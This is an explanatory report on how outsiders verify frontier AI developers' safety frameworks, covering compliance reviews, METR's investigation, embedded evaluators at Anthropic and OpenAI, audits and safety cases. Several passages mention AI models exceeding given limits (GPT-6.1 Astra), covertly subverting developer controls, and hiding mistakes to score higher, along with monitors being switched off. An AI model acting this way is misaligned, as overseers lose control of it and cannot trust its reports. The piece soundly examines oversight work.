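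On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

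Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on November 30, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

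Astra is the clearest case of a framework affecting a release, because OpenAI applied a level from its framework and then restricted access. It is harder to tell whether the framework or ordinary caution stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's delay came nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so a company can evidently hold back without such a pledge, though it is then also free to resume whenever it likes.

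### Six ways to check

Outsiders have several ways of finding out whether a developer follows its framework, some of them still only planned:

| Method | What the checker can see | Who pays | What the public gets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | What the developer agrees to show | The developer | What the developer agrees to release | Implementation |
| Incident investigation | Records and staff connected with one incident | The investigators' own organisations, if they refuse company money | A report | Implementation, after something has gone wrong |
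| Embedded evaluators | Agreed models, records and staff, over weeks or months | Varies; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Reports, with redactions | So far, mostly adequacy |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | What the auditor needs to judge compliance | Presumably the developer | A redacted report | Implementation, and conformity with the law |
| EU information request | Documents, and the model itself if the Commission evaluates it | The EU | Possibly nothing, unless the Commission takes action | Any of the three |
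| Safety case for a training run | The developer's own evidence | The developer | What the developer publishes | Adequacy |

The simplest way to check whether a company is following its framework is a compliance review. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party do the review, and sets out options from minimal to comprehensive. The paper acknowledges that a review can leak secrets, cost money and embarrass the company.

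Anthropic has promised an annual review that covers only procedure. A reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a risk report and that the company published it on time, without assessing whether the report's conclusions were correct.

Anthropic's policy also provides for a different kind of review, in which outside experts judge the reasoning in a risk report. The reviewers would see almost the whole report, must have no financial interest in the company, and could publish their criticisms if they left out confidential details. These are good terms, but the review is required only when a model both crosses the threshold for automating AI research and has a risk report from which Anthropic has redacted something important in the public version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

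An AI developer's own staff may be better placed than any reviewer to notice violations of its framework, because they know where to look. Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

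Even so, the public learned more about how these agents behaved than it could have from any framework. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them.

An investigation like this depends on staff who are willing to talk. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report. The stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

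### The embedded evaluators

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their first task would be to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also points out that METR itself discloses close social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

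In its first large assessment at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff saw internal figures on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed employees. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

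Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

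METR published an awkward finding about a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. This is some evidence against Gyges on independence, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. The assessment also wasn't a compliance review. It is relevant to one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, which depends on AI doubling the rate of progress, but the policy compares that rate with the rate before AI contributed much to research, not last year's rate.

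OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary, as the assessors' own announcements show, among them Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, who need approval to question most staff |
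| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

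Under Apollo's rules on conversations, if an engineer tells an assessor that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Both views appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics.

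The choice of subjects may matter more than access. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if all four went well, the public would still not know whether OpenAI does what its framework requires.

### Safety cases for training runs

The July incident happened during a test inside OpenAI, so a review just before public release would have come too late. In September OpenAI proposed writing safety cases for training runs.

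Apollo's assignment shows what such a safety case might contain. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the behaviour hasn't occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim needs different evidence. To check the first, an assessor might search training records for cases where a model earned a higher score by hiding a mistake.

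This arrangement partly answers Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because OpenAI makes the case and Apollo looks for evidence against it. But OpenAI decides what Apollo sees, so Apollo may miss a problem that OpenAI hasn't thought of either.

Anthropic's August risk report has a similar structure, with eight claims about models that might act against the company's intentions. It is fairly candid about uncertainty, and one claim is only that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from certain hidden faults. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own model. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology of one of the company's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

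### Checks that a developer can't refuse

A developer can end or decline to renew all of these arrangements except the Illinois audits and the EU's powers. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies that don't cooperate. It also sees the frameworks of developers that follow the EU code, so it could compare what a company promised with what the company did. None of OpenAI's four assessors has agreed to make that comparison. How well the Commission does this will depend on whether it has enough people who can read a training record and notice what is missing.

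In his November 30 essay, Amodei called for a US law that would go further. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release or internal training if they judged the risk unacceptable. Developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators and could not remove them over unfavorable findings.
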